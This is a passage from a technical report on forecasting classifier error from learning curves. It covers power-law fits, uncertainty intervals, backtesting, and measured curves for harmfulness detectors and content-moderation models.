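A disagreement of 0.7 points at 2,000 examples grows to 1.6 points after one more doubling and to more than 9 points in the limit. Larger anchors help only if the team measures them more precisely or spaces them further apart. With 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples, mismeasuring the third error by the same amounts gives floors of −5% and 7.4%, because the gains are smaller and closer in size.

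Noise also tends to push the fitted floor and exponent in the same direction. In the table, the true exponent is 0.5, but the fitted exponent is 0.27 when the third error is too low and 0.79 when it is too high. Cortes and colleagues found the opposite pattern across three real tasks, where harder tasks had higher floors and smaller exponents, so noise in the fits is unlikely to explain their result.

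### Putting a range on the forecast

Fitting software usually reports a standard error for each parameter, calculated from how quickly the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses this method for curves of accuracy against compute. In the running example, if each of the four errors has independent noise of 0.2 points, the approximate standard errors are 0.4 points for the forecast at 8,000 examples, 1.0 point for the forecast at 64,000 and 1.8 points for the floor.

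These figures assume that the team knows how noisy each anchor is, for example from repeated runs. If it instead estimates the noise from how far the anchors fall from the fitted curve, four anchors are far too few. Fitting three parameters to four anchors leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the noise, so a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual two.

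Standard errors also rely on an approximation in which the set of good fits is an ellipse. In a synthetic example with a single input, Mlodozeniec and Frei found that the set was long and curved. The table above is similarly lopsided, since equal mistakes in opposite directions in the third error lowered the floor by 6.7 points but raised it by only 2.7.

A bootstrap interval avoids this approximation. The team resamples its runs with replacement at each anchor, averages them, refits the curve and records the forecast. It repeats this at least a thousand times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of forecasts. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives bootstrap intervals for exponents fitted to learning curves. A team with a safety classifier should resample the test items too, because all its runs share one test set. It should also save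 a, b and α together for each refit, since combining the highest floor from one refit with the exponent from another would produce a curve that doesn't fit the data.

The interval should widen as the forecast goes further. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows with synthetic runs that this happens even when the floor is known, because a small error in the exponent matters more with every tenfold increase. Having to estimate the floor adds uncertainty.

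None of these intervals accounts for the possibility that the formula is wrong. Mohr and van Rijn illustrate this with four noiseless points that don't lie on any power law. Refitting would give the same curve each time, so the interval would have zero width, yet the curve would not pass through all the measured points. The team should therefore fit more than one formula and hold out the largest anchor to check the forecasts. In the example, drawing a power law with no floor through the errors at 500 and 2,000 gives a forecast of 7.8% at 4,000, while the measured error is 8.2%. This 0.4-point gap counts against the curve with no floor, but only weakly if the noise is about as large.

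### Bayesian fits and learned extrapolation

A Bayesian fit begins with a prior, which assigns a plausibility to each possible curve before the team sees any errors. It then gives more weight to the curves that match the measurements. This produces a distribution of forecasts, from which the team can calculate, for example, the probability that the error at 8,000 examples will be below 7%.

*A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (Harvey, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. The method is meant for teams planning to increase their data by 2, 10 or 50 times, and the researchers tested it on six datasets with a focus on medical images. According to Turan and colleagues, it relies on an expert's judgement about where accuracy will level off. This is sensible when the expert has good grounds,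 such as knowing how often trained reviewers disagree. But if the measurements provide little evidence about that limit, the estimate will mostly reflect the expert's judgement.

Another approach is to train a neural network to extrapolate the curve. *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Adriaensen, 2023) describes a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on artificial curves drawn from a prior. Given the start of a new curve, it produces a Bayesian forecast in a single pass. It gave competitive results on 20,000 real curves from 53 datasets, but these were training curves, which track performance as training proceeds. Forecasting the value of more labels would require training such a network on curves that vary the number of examples.

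Turan and colleagues used a database of past learning curves. Their method picks the 100 curves most similar to the new one, extracts the main ways in which they vary, and combines these patterns with the measured points. The calculation has a single exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on a starting guess. On this database, which included many irregular curves, the method forecast better on average than the standard formulas. But the curves stop at 100 training examples, and the method gives a single forecast with no uncertainty interval. Past curves can't directly show what happens at sizes none of them reached, so this approach is better suited to forecasting accuracy at a planned training-set size than to estimating the ceiling.

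### Why planned-size accuracy is easier to forecast

The ceiling requires an estimate of the floor itself. Planned-size accuracy mostly requires an estimate of the remaining gains between the largest anchor and the planned size, and the floor cancels out of a gain:

e(n) − e(m) = b·(n^(−α) − m^(−α))

*Skaling* (2026) uses this fact to fit scaling laws by fitting the differences between losses first and working out the floor afterwards. With the standard formula, this reduced the error of distant forecasts from 2.46% to 0.79% on one dataset and from 5.17% to 3.67% on another. Laber and colleagues, who simulated larger datasets instead of fitting a power law, also found gains easier to estimate than error rates. When they forecast from 50 examples to 150, the standard deviation was at most about one percentage point for the estimated gain and 5 to 7 points for the estimated error rate. Much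 of the error rate's standard deviation came from measuring the starting error with only 50 examples, and a large separate test set would reduce it.

A team can estimate a range for the error at the planned training-set size without choosing a formula, by assuming only that more data never hurts and that each doubling brings no more improvement than the one before. In the running example, the last doubling cut the error by 1.3 points, to 8.2%. The error at 8,000 examples should therefore be between 6.9% and 8.2%, apart from measurement noise. At 64,000 examples, four doublings away, the range is 2.9% to 8.2%. With unlimited data, gains of 1.3 points per doubling could continue until no errors were left, so under these assumptions the floor could be anywhere from zero to 8.2%.

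## How accurate such forecasts have been in ordinary classification

A researcher can test a learning-curve forecast by making it from a small pilot portion of a large labelled dataset, then training on the whole dataset and comparing the results. In tests on ordinary text classification, forecasts over roughly a tenfold increase in data have usually missed by about one percentage point or less when the pilot contained thousands of examples. On images, with only about five examples per class, they have missed by nine points on average.

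### Forecasts from pilot data

Johnson, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting accuracy on large datasets from smaller pilot data*, used fastText, a fast and simple text classifier, on eight collections of reviews, news stories and other documents. They trained it on 13 amounts of data, from 1% of each collection to all of it, with 1,079 combinations of settings and eight random orderings of the data. They used four of the collections to choose a forecasting method, and tested it on the other four. They chose the power law with offset, fitted with more weight on the larger training sets.

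The typical forecast missed the final error rate by 2.0% of its value when the pilot was half the data, and by 9.9% when it was a tenth. The paper's text describes this difference as tenfold, but its results table shows a fivefold one. For a classifier with a final error rate of 5%, these misses would be 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points. The misses varied widely between datasets. Forecasts from a tenth of the data missed by 2% on one set of Amazon reviews and by 19% on a set of Chinese news stories.

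The study also supports retuning at every anchor. When Johnson and colleagues tuned the settings only once, on the whole pilot, the typical forecast error rose from 9.9% to 15.1% for the smaller pilots and from 2.0% to 3.2% for the larger ones. But even the smaller pilots were large for safety work, since a tenth of the smallest test collection is 45,000 documents.

Chang, Rashid and colleagues (2023) used some smaller pilots in *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding*. They trained a six-layer transformer on four text-classification tasks, fitted curves to its accuracy when trained on 1% to 10% of the data, and used them to forecast its accuracy when trained on 55% to 100%. For the smallest task, judging whether film reviews were positive, 10% was about 1,700 reviews. Forecasts from a combination of three formulas were off by about 0.9 percentage points on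 average. That error is small for a classifier that is 85% accurate but large for one that is 99% accurate, because it is nearly as big as that classifier's entire 1% error rate.

Chang and colleagues also estimated the final accuracy from the accuracy at the point where the curve seemed to flatten. These estimates were off by 2.4 to 5.6 points, much more than those from a fitted curve.

A power law fitted to a very small pilot often falls too slowly, because on logarithmic axes the error follows a bend before it settles into a straight line. Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, therefore proposed a "piecewise power law". The logarithm of the error is a quadratic function of the logarithm of the training set size up to a switching point, and a linear function beyond it. Five early measurements give little information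 about where the switching point should be, so a second model predicts it from the learning curves of other datasets.

The method was tested on 16 image datasets with a network pretrained on a large general image collection. For most datasets, the fit used one to five images per class. The ordinary power law missed by 9.2 points on average, ranging from 1 point on a flower dataset to 26 on a car-model dataset. The piecewise version cut the average error to 5.8 points, and the error was still 3.8 points with the best switching point chosen in hindsight.

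| Test | Data used for the fit | Data size forecast | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues, 4 text datasets | Up to 10% | 100% | 9.9% of the final error rate |
| Johnson and colleagues, 4 text datasets | Up to 50% | 100% | 2.0% of the final error rate |
| Chang and colleagues, 4 text datasets | Up to 10% | 55–100% | 0.9 points |
| Jain and colleagues, 16 image datasets | About 5 images per class | 10–100% | 9.2 points (piecewise: 5.8) |
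| Jain and colleagues, 16 image datasets | Up to 30% | 35–100% | 3.2 points (piecewise: 1.6) |
| Jain and colleagues, 16 image datasets | Up to 50% | 55–100% | 1.4 points (piecewise: 0.8) |

The misses shrink as the pilot grows, partly because the forecasts then have less far to go.

Training details may matter as much as the formula. Mahmood and colleagues reported that power-law forecasts missed by 39 points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Jain and colleagues fitted curves on up to 10% of the same dataset and missed by 0.9 points, but they warn that the two figures may not be comparable because the subsets and the training procedure differed. A team can't assume that a forecasting method's published error rate will apply to its own classifier.

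### Newer studies

The text classifiers in these tests are small and simple by the standards of 2026. Researchers have since applied the method more widely, but many of the newer results measure how well a curve fits, which is an easier test than forecasting.

One newer test used linear probes, though on images instead of text. Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, trained probes on top of four fixed image models to detect 21 findings in chest X-rays. They fitted a power law to the ordinary area under the ROC curve at small numbers of positive cases, then compared its forecast with the result on all the available data. The average forecast error fell quickly until the fit included about 50 to 100 positive cases, and more slowly after that.

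Nechaev and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that 50 labelled cases are enough to forecast final performance accurately. Much of their evidence is a correlation between the early slope and the final score, and that correlation could be strong even if every forecast were ten points too high. They also required the fitted ceiling to be between 0.8 and 1, although the weakest of the four models scored below 0.8 on 17 of the 21 findings even when trained on all the data.

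*Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* reports 1,648 curves fitted by 127 graduate students who followed one protocol. The power law with offset had an R² above 0.8 in 77.7% of them. These fits used every measured size, so they don't measure forecast accuracy. The more useful result is that exponents varied by about 14% between different students' versions of the protocol, even with the same random seed.

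If the floor is known, a 14% change in the exponent has little effect on a forecast over a moderate distance. Suppose the removable part of the error is 3.2 points at 4,000 examples. At 40,000 examples, it falls to 1.0 point with an exponent of 0.5 and to 0.9 with an exponent of 0.57. The study marks any extrapolation beyond ten times the measured data as unreliable. One of its own fits supports that caution, since it used a dataset of 1,000 rows and implied that a linear model would need 2.8 billion examples to reach the target.

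In medicine, *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes the accuracy of extrapolation as variable and cites better results when researchers added similar data from elsewhere. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026) fits a logarithmic curve to the accuracy of classifiers for motion-sensor readings. Such a curve may work for forecasting accuracy at a dataset size close to those already tested, but it rises without limit, so it can't give an accuracy ceiling.

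Forecasts of a language model's loss have been far more accurate. The formula in *Predictable Scale* (2025) predicted the loss of a model with 25.1 billion parameters to within 0.47%, although that model was more than ten times larger than any used for the fit. Across all test cases, its error averaged 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for an older formula. But *Predictable Scale* fitted a whole grid of model and dataset sizes and forecast a smooth average loss. A team with five anchors and a few thousand labels shouldn't expect the same precision for its classifier's error rate.

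### The Learning Curves Database

Most of these methods assume that error keeps falling as data are added, and that each new example helps less than the last. In 2022, Mohr and colleagues published the Learning Curves Database 1.0, with curves for 20 learning algorithms on about 200 datasets, and concluded that the large majority behaved this way. Yan and colleagues then built version 1.1, with 28 algorithms, 265 datasets and four times as many training-set sizes. Each curve in version 1.1 is an average of 25 repeats, from five choices of test data combined with five splits of the remaining data.

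To find curves that got worse with more data, they tested whether the largest rise in error between any two sizes was statistically significant across the repeats. To find curves that failed to flatten, they looked for points significantly above a straight line between two other points. About 14% of curves failed at least one test, both in the full database and in a more carefully chosen set of 72 datasets. Only 8% failed in version 1.0, whose curves have fewer points.

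At a 5% significance level, up to 5% of well-behaved curves could fail the tests by chance. But the tests correct strictly for the number of comparisons, so they probably miss some real violations.

Yan and colleagues describe three kinds of irregular curve:

- **Peaking:** the error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again.
- **Dipping:** the error falls at first, then rises and doesn't recover within the measured range.
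- **Sudden improvement, or a "phase transition":** the error drops abruptly after a stretch of slow progress.

A few algorithms produced most of the violations. The table shows what share of each algorithm's curves on the 72 datasets failed a test. Standardizing means putting all input features on a common scale before training.

| Algorithm | Any violation | Peaking | Dipping | Any violation after standardizing |
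|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (many small decision trees) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 1.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Logistic regression | 4.2% | 0% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Small neural network | 29.2% | 8.3% | 2.8% | 6.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 48.6% | 37.5% | 1.4% | 51.4% |
| Support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel | 65.3% | 2.8% | 56.9% | 47.2% |

Linear discriminant analysis, which draws a straight boundary between classes, had a peak in error when the number of training examples was close to the number of input features, because it then had barely enough data to estimate how the features vary together. The sudden improvements occurred in the neural networks. Yan and colleagues identified these by eye and so give no rate for them. Standardizing or otherwise rescaling the features always removed the sudden improvements.

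Irregular curves are much harder to fit. For a power law with four parameters, the typical squared error was more than ten times larger on curves that rose somewhere than on curves that never did (a bit more than three times larger in terms of the error itself). The same was true of curves that failed to flatten. These figures measure the fit to the points used to fit the formula, and Yan and colleagues did not test forecasts. A forecast could go wrong despite a good fit, because a pilot that ends just before a peak can look perfectly regular.

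The database contains only tabular data, and the algorithms ran with default settings, not tuned ones, so applying its results to language models is an inference. Logistic regression behaved well, which is mildly reassuring because many probes are logistic regressions on a model's activations. But the error of a probe based on linear discriminant analysis with 4,096 activations as features might peak near 4,096 examples, which could be where the pilot data run out. A regular curve also does not have to be a power law. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that, of the one-parameter formulas it compared, a different levelling-off formula best described the effect of adding labels.

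### When the last measured point is enough

A forecast is only worth making if it beats the simplest guess, which is that the error will stay where it was at the largest anchor. *Comparing Learning Curve Extrapolation Methods in different Contexts* (Kielhöfer, 2024) tested this guess against two forecasting methods on version 1.0 of the database. One used a four-parameter formula that had done better than the power law in earlier tests. The other found the four most similar curves from other datasets, rescaled them and averaged their values at the target size.

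Picking whichever of two algorithms was ahead at the last measured point worked better than extrapolating both curves with the formula. When the target was 4,096 examples, the formula did worse for about three quarters of the pairs and didn't help on average at any pilot size. The simple rule amounts to assuming that the two curves won't cross. Extrapolation can predict a crossing, but with noisy points it probably predicts many that never happen.

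Picking the current leader is still risky with very little data, and it chose the wrong algorithm more than 30% of the time from the smallest pilots. Yan and colleagues tried a related procedure that repeatedly drops the worst performers as the training sets grow. They tested it on a group of five algorithms whose learning curves often crossed. It picked neither of the best two about 80% of the time when it started at 16 examples, and did better when it started at 59.

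The formula forecast the accuracy itself better than the flat line did on average, by up to about four percentage points for small pilots. The curves from other datasets did better still when the largest anchor was less than about a fifth to a tenth of the target size. From a single anchor of 16 examples, they forecast accuracy at 4,096 examples to within about ten percentage points.

So a team that only needs to choose between two designs can usually train both on all its data and keep the better one, unless it has a particular reason to expect their learning curves to cross. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with the more complex trees ahead when there were more data. Extrapolation matters more when the team must decide whether the planned accuracy will be good enough to launch, or whether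 to pay for more labels. The flat line can't help with the second decision because it implies that more labels would not improve accuracy.

### What theory predicts about the shape

A simple model shows where power laws can come from. Suppose that every input belongs to one of many kinds, and that a classifier handles a kind correctly once it has seen one example of it. If kind k turns up with probability pₖ, the chance that n training examples include none of that kind is (1 − pₖ)ⁿ. The expected error is therefore

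e(n) = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ

Novikov (2026) uses this model in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* to argue that the curve's shape depends mainly on how often different situations occur. With 1,000 equally common kinds of situation, the error is about 37% after 1,000 examples, 14% after 2,000 and 2% after 4,000. This exponential decline is much faster than a power law.

Suppose there is a long tail of rare kinds of example, with the kth most common kind having a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+β)). After n examples, the classifier has probably seen most kinds whose frequency is above 1/n, and its error is roughly the total frequency of the rest. That total shrinks as a power law in n with exponent β/(1 + β), which is 0.5 when β is 1, as in the running example. Harmful requests may well have such a tail, with a few common kinds and a great many unusual ones.

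The model leaves out generalization, so the classifier learns nothing about one kind of example from seeing another. In this version, the error also falls to zero. Novikov keeps the error above zero by letting the classifier forget what it has learned.

Other arguments give other exponents. If the removable error comes from random variation between training sets, a standard statistical argument gives 0.5. Amari and Murata's result for classifiers that output probabilities gives 1. In Peterson's nearest-neighbour problem, the removable error is close to 1.5/n² for large n, so the exponent is 2. If the two classes are equally common and far enough apart, the nearest-neighbour rule's error falls exponentially, as 2^(−n).

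Measured exponents are often lower. Viering and Loog report a range of 0.07 to 0.35 from a large study of deep networks by Hestness and colleagues. In the tabular study by the 127 students, the median was about 0.33 for random forests and 0.83 for linear models. A team can't look up the right exponent in advance, so it has to estimate the exponent along with the curve's other parameters.

No theorem fills this gap. Learning theory provides upper limits on error, but these hold for the worst possible distribution of data, which may differ at each training-set size. The curve for one real task only has to stay below the limit, so it can fall much faster than the limit does, or fall unevenly.

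Bousquet and colleagues proved a sharper result, which Viering and Loog also cover. If some rule in the family being learned makes no errors, the best possible learner's error falls exponentially, as a power law, or arbitrarily slowly, depending on the family. But real labels contain mistakes, and a team's classifier may not be the best possible learner.

Studies also disagree about which formula fits learning curves best. In one study in the review, which used decision trees on 121 datasets, an exponential had the lowest error on 64 datasets and the power law with offset on 13. Several other studies found that the power law did best, including one that tested extrapolation. Even a very good fit wouldn't explain the curve's shape, since Novikov finds that three different mechanisms can produce indistinguishable curves.

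### Running a backtest

A team can backtest a learning-curve formula on its own data. It fits the formula only to the errors measured at smaller training-set sizes, forecasts the errors at the largest sizes, and compares those forecasts with the measured errors.

Suppose the team has 4,000 labelled examples and plans to have 16,000, a fourfold increase. It hides all results above 1,000 examples and fits the curve to anchors at 125, 250, 500 and 1,000, so that the backtest also covers a fourfold increase. Before looking at the hidden results, it writes down the formula, the weights, the bounds and the largest error it would accept. It must not use the hidden results for tuning, because that would leak information into the forecast.

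In the running example, the error is 11.3% with 1,000 examples and 8.2% with 4,000. If the formula forecasts 8.6% for 4,000 examples, it misses by 0.4 points. The flat-line guess of 11.3% misses by 3.1 points, so the formula's miss is 87% smaller. The team should make this comparison every time, because the flat-line guess also misses by little when the curve has hardly moved. It should also compare the miss with the improvement still expected. Going from 4,000 to 16,000 examples should reduce the error by only 1.6 points, so another miss of 0.4 points would be a quarter of the expected gain.

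One backtest can succeed by luck, so the team can repeat it with new random orderings of the data, as Johnson and colleagues did eight times. It can also repeat it at other sizes, such as forecasting accuracy at 2,000 examples from the curve up to 500. These repeats aren't independent, since they reuse the same examples and test set. An organization that has already built ten classifiers can get better evidence by running the backtest on all ten to see how far off the forecasts usually are.

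If the team tries five formulas and keeps the one that best forecasts the error at 4,000, that error is no longer a fair test of the formula. The team should choose the formula using the 2,000 anchor and save 4,000 for the final check. Viering and Loog recommend splitting the points of a learning curve this way for the same reason people split ordinary data.

Longer forecasts are harder to test. Forecasting from 4,000 examples to 40,000 calls for a tenfold backtest, from 400 to 4,000, with the curve fitted to training sets of sizes such as 50, 100, 200 and 400. If 10% of the data are harmful, the smallest set has only about five harmful examples. Jain and colleagues found that the power law often fails in that range, so a poor result might not mean that it would also fail between 4,000 and 40,000. The team could run a fourfold backtest instead, but passing it would be much weaker evidence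 for a tenfold forecast than for a fourfold one.

A pass shows that the formula worked for this classifier, on these data, over the range tested, but it is weak evidence about the accuracy ceiling. The three curves in the running example, with floors of 0%, 5% and 7%, differ by only about 0.2 points at 4,000 examples, so a backtest there could hardly distinguish them. A pass also can't rule out a peak or an early plateau beyond the largest anchor. Because the hidden examples come from the same pool as the rest, it gives no assurance about data from another source. But if the forecast misses by much more than the noise can explain, and the anchors weren't tiny, the team shouldn't use that formula to forecast even further ahead.

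## Learning curves measured on safety classifiers

Some measured learning curves for safety classifiers are still rising when the data run out, one is flat throughout, and one is flat at first and then jumps. The main measurements are in Meta's study of content moderation and a 2026 comparison of five harmfulness detectors. Neither study tests a forecast of final accuracy or gives a curve for hate speech alone. To estimate how far off a forecast is likely to be, a team still has to rely on the tests with ordinary text classifiers.

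### Five detectors at four training-set sizes

In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared detectors that try to predict early on whether a chatbot's reply will be harmful. Their own detector, also called ForeSight, uses the chatbot's internal activations just after its first token (a word or part of one). They trained each detector on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a pool from five datasets and used the same test items each time. They measured F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct) and is high only when both are.

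| Detector | 25% of the data | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForeSight | 63.4 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Latent Guard | 62.8 | 65.4 | 66.6 | 68.8 |
| RoBERTa | 49.8 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| TPC | 31.3 | 31.3 | 44.0 | 46.1 |
| MULI | 43.7 | 43.0 | 44.3 | 45.9 |

ForeSight and Latent Guard were still improving at the largest training set size, while MULI's score barely changed. RoBERTa's score was identical to two decimal places at every size, which suggests that its predictions never changed. Its curve is probably flat because training failed, not because the model had reached its limit. TPC's curve was just as flat up to half the data but then rose almost 13 points, so a team with only the first half would have seen no reason to collect the rest.

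These numbers allow a small backtest, with 100 minus F1 as the error. A power law with offset, drawn through ForeSight's first three points, forecasts an F1 of 70.7 with all the data. The measured score was 72.1. Assuming no further gain would have given a worse forecast of 70.0, but the power law still missed about two thirds of the last gain.

The ceiling is far less certain. The first three points imply a ceiling of 72.2, which ForeSight had nearly reached with the full pool. Replacing the 75% score with the 100% score raises the estimate to 80.2. The full pool contains only about 2,100 to 2,400 training examples, and the test set has at most about 300 items. Wang and colleagues report no error bars, and differences of a point or two could easily be noise.

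The scores may also be higher than the same detectors would get on ordinary traffic, because the study kept only the replies that three language models all labelled the same way. This filter removed 13% of one chatbot's replies and 24% of the other's, presumably including many of the hardest cases.

### Meta's moderation classifiers

Liu and colleagues compared supervised training with reinforcement learning by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on three moderation tasks from Meta's production data. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce the labels it is given. In reinforcement learning, it makes several attempts at each example, called rollouts, and writes out its reasoning and a verdict in each one. The training procedure scores each rollout and makes the model more likely to produce rollouts like those that scored above the average for that example.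 The score can depend on the verdict alone, or also on the format, the length and another model's assessment of the reasoning.

Their main metric is recall at 90% precision, the share of violations caught at the threshold where 90% of flagged items are real violations. A recall of 60% at this precision corresponds to a false positive rate of about 0.74% if 10% of content breaks the rules, but about 0.07% if 1% does. A curve measured on a test set with many violations would therefore overestimate this recall for traffic in which they are rare.

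Liu and colleagues trained classifiers with reinforcement learning on 661 examples for the first task, 836 for the second and 200 for the third. These classifiers often matched or beat ones trained with supervised learning on tens of thousands of examples. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training on thousands of examples typically raised recall by 5 to 15 percentage points, but the gain was much smaller after supervised training on tens of thousands.

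A learning curve therefore depends on the training method as well as on the model and the task. A team that fitted a curve to supervised runs on 661 examples might conclude that it needed tens of thousands more labels, when a different training method could do as well with the labels it had. Part of the difference may come from the data, though, because the reinforcement-learning examples were a small, high-quality set chosen in the same way as the dataset that defines Meta's ground truth.

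Liu and colleagues describe S-shaped improvement with more training data, more rollouts and more optimization steps. But the horizontal axis in their data-scaling plot is the number of tokens, not labelled examples.

| What they increased | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.6 to 9.6 billion | Low recall up to 1.2 billion, a sharp rise at 2.4 billion, roughly flat from 4.8 billion |
| Rollouts per example | 8 to 128 | First task: 0.17 at 8, 0.65 at 64, 0.55 at 128. Second task: 0.53 at 8, 0.64 at 128 |
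| Batch size | 128 to 4,096 | First task: recall of 0.18 at 128, 0.81 at 1,024, 0.85 from 2,048 |

None of these is a learning curve over examples. If the token runs also used a few hundred examples, the model must have processed the same examples repeatedly to reach billions of tokens. The plateau would then be closer to the end of a training curve. More labels might still have helped. The main comparison used one set of reinforcement-learning examples per task, so it can't show how much recall would rise if the first task had 6,610 examples instead of 661.

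The batch-size results, where one setting moved recall from 0.18 to 0.85, are another reason to retune at every anchor.

The way the team reads a score from the model also affects recall. A model that reasons before answering has usually reached its conclusion by the time it gives the verdict, so nearly all its scores are close to 0 or 1. There may then be no threshold that gives 90% precision and still catches many violations. On the third task, recall was 0.05 when the score came from a single verdict, and 0.59 when the model gave a first verdict, answered narrower questions about the content and then gave a final verdict. A recall near zero at an early anchor may therefore have little to do with how few examples the classifier has seen.

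### Sixty-one examples instead of 677

In another experiment on the first task, Liu and colleagues used a different model, Qwen3 8B, to generate six answers to each of 677 training examples. They then compared reinforcement learning on all the examples with training on subsets.

| Training examples | Number | F1 | 95% interval or range reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 | 0.86–0.89 |
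| Those on which the six answers disagreed | 61 | 0.88 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Those with six correct answers | 566 | 0.79 | 0.77–0.81 |

The 61 examples did as well as the full set and much better than the 566 easy ones. Liu and colleagues count this result as a hundredfold gain in data efficiency over supervised training. The reported group sizes add up to 703, not 677, so the counts are uncertain, but an error of that size wouldn't explain the result.

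Finding disagreements doesn't require labels, so a team could look for them first and send only those examples to its reviewers. The team would then need a new learning curve, because a curve fitted to random examples doesn't describe selected ones.

### An upper bound from repeated answers

Liu and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate how much reinforcement learning could still improve a supervised classifier. They assume that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose correct answers it can already produce. They ask the classifier for up to 32 answers per item and find the chance that at least one is correct. That chance minus the accuracy of a single answer is a loose upper bound on the gain.

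On the second task, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a single answer from 72%, the supervised model's score, to 82%. The chance that at least half of 32 answers were correct rose from 77% to 83%. So taking a vote among the supervised model's answers would have achieved roughly half of the ten-point gain without further training.

The bound is especially loose for a classifier with two possible verdicts. If the model gives the right verdict on an item only 10% of the time, the chance of at least one right verdict in 32 tries is still 1 − 0.9³², or 97%, so the item counts as almost solved. The bound also covers only the gain from reinforcement learning on top of one supervised model, so it can't replace an estimate of how accurate the classifier could become with more labels.

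### Why fine-tuned language models can start slowly

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that was pretrained on a large body of text, from which it has already learned a good deal about harmful content. In *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro, 2025), a small Llama model sorted posts into safe, borderline and unsafe with 50% accuracy when given only instructions. Adding three examples of each class to the instructions raised accuracy to 80% without any further training. Nine examples can hardly teach a model what harm is, so they probably helped it use what it had learned in pretraining.

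Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, put this head start into the learning curve. Their formula for the loss after fine-tuning on D examples is

L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

E is the floor, B the coefficient and β the exponent, as in the power law with offset. The new term, D_l, stands for the data the model has in effect already learned in pretraining. If D_l is zero, the two formulas are the same. Because D_l is added to D^β rather than to D, it is equivalent to D_l^(1/β) examples.

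Suppose the result is an error rate, with E = 0.05, B = 8, β = 0.5 and D_l = 20. The head start is then equivalent to 400 examples, because the square root of 400 is 20.

| Training examples | Error | Gain from the last fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37.0% | |
| 100 | 31.7% | 5.3 points |
| 400 | 25.0% | 6.7 points |
| 1,600 | 18.3% | 6.7 points |
| 6,400 | 13.0% | 5.3 points |
| 25,600 | 9.4% | 3.6 points |

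The gains grow before they shrink, which can't happen under a power law with offset. Plotted against log D, the rectified law is exactly a logistic S-curve, steepest where D^β equals D_l. A model with a substantial head start should therefore show S-shaped improvement, even if the metric is a smooth loss.

Lin and colleagues tested the rectified law on 30 language models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on three tasks (translation, summarization and following mixed instructions), using between 200 and 1,638,400 examples and retuning the settings. The law's average deviation from the measured losses, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.007, compared with 0.036 for an older formula, L(D) = (B/D^β + E)^α, which also has four adjustable parameters. On logarithmic axes, the older formula's curve can only flatten, but many of the measured curves first became steeper,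 in what Lin and colleagues call the "pre-power phase".

### What happens when the pilot covers only the early phase

The published losses for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, show that a curve fitted to early points can give badly wrong forecasts. On the mixed-instruction task, GPT-2's loss fell from 4.386 with 200 examples to 3.890 with 3,200. The next table extends a straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes, and does the same for a later pair of points and for a larger model, OPT-6.7B.

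| Model | Points used | Examples at the target | Forecast loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 200 and 3,200 | 25,600 | 3.56 | 3.27 |
| GPT-2 | 200 and 3,200 | 1,638,400 | 2.97 | 1.79 |
| GPT-2 | 25,600 and 102,400 | 1,638,400 | 1.81 | 1.79 |
| OPT-6.7B | 200 and 3,200 | 1,638,400 | 1.71 | 1.70 |

The forecast for the full dataset is 66% too high when it is fitted to GPT-2's early points. Noise can't explain the error, because the three repeats at each early size gave almost the same loss. A forecast from GPT-2's later points is almost exact over a sixteenfold increase in data.

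The cautious range that assumes no further doubling helps more than the last measured one also fails here. GPT-2's loss fell by 0.170 in the doubling from 1,600 to 3,200. Three more doublings at that rate would bring the loss to 3.38 at 25,600. That is the lowest loss the range allows, but the measured loss was 3.27. A team should check that its gains have begun to shrink before using this range.

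OPT-6.7B had no visible slow early phase, and the rectified law fitted its curve no better than the older formula did. Lin and colleagues found that stronger pretrained models leave the early phase sooner, and that almost all models had left it once their loss fell below 2.2. OPT-6.7B was already below that with 200 examples. Since safety classifiers are now often built on models at least this large, many teams may never see the early phase. However, the 2.2 threshold is for loss on generated text and doesn't apply to the loss of a two-class classifier.

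A better formula isn't necessarily the best forecasting method. Lin and colleagues also tried a simpler procedure:

1. Train on the largest available sample, then keep halving it.
2. Fit a straight line on logarithmic axes to the three largest sizes.
3. Add smaller sizes one at a time, and stop when one is more than five standard deviations from the line.
4. Extend the line to the full dataset.

With 1/512 of the data, this procedure's forecasts had an average correlation of 0.66 with the models' final performance. Fitting the whole rectified law gave 0.59, and ranking models by their current loss gave 0.39. OPT-6.7B had the lowest loss of all 30 models on the mixed-instruction task at 3,200 examples but finished 22nd.

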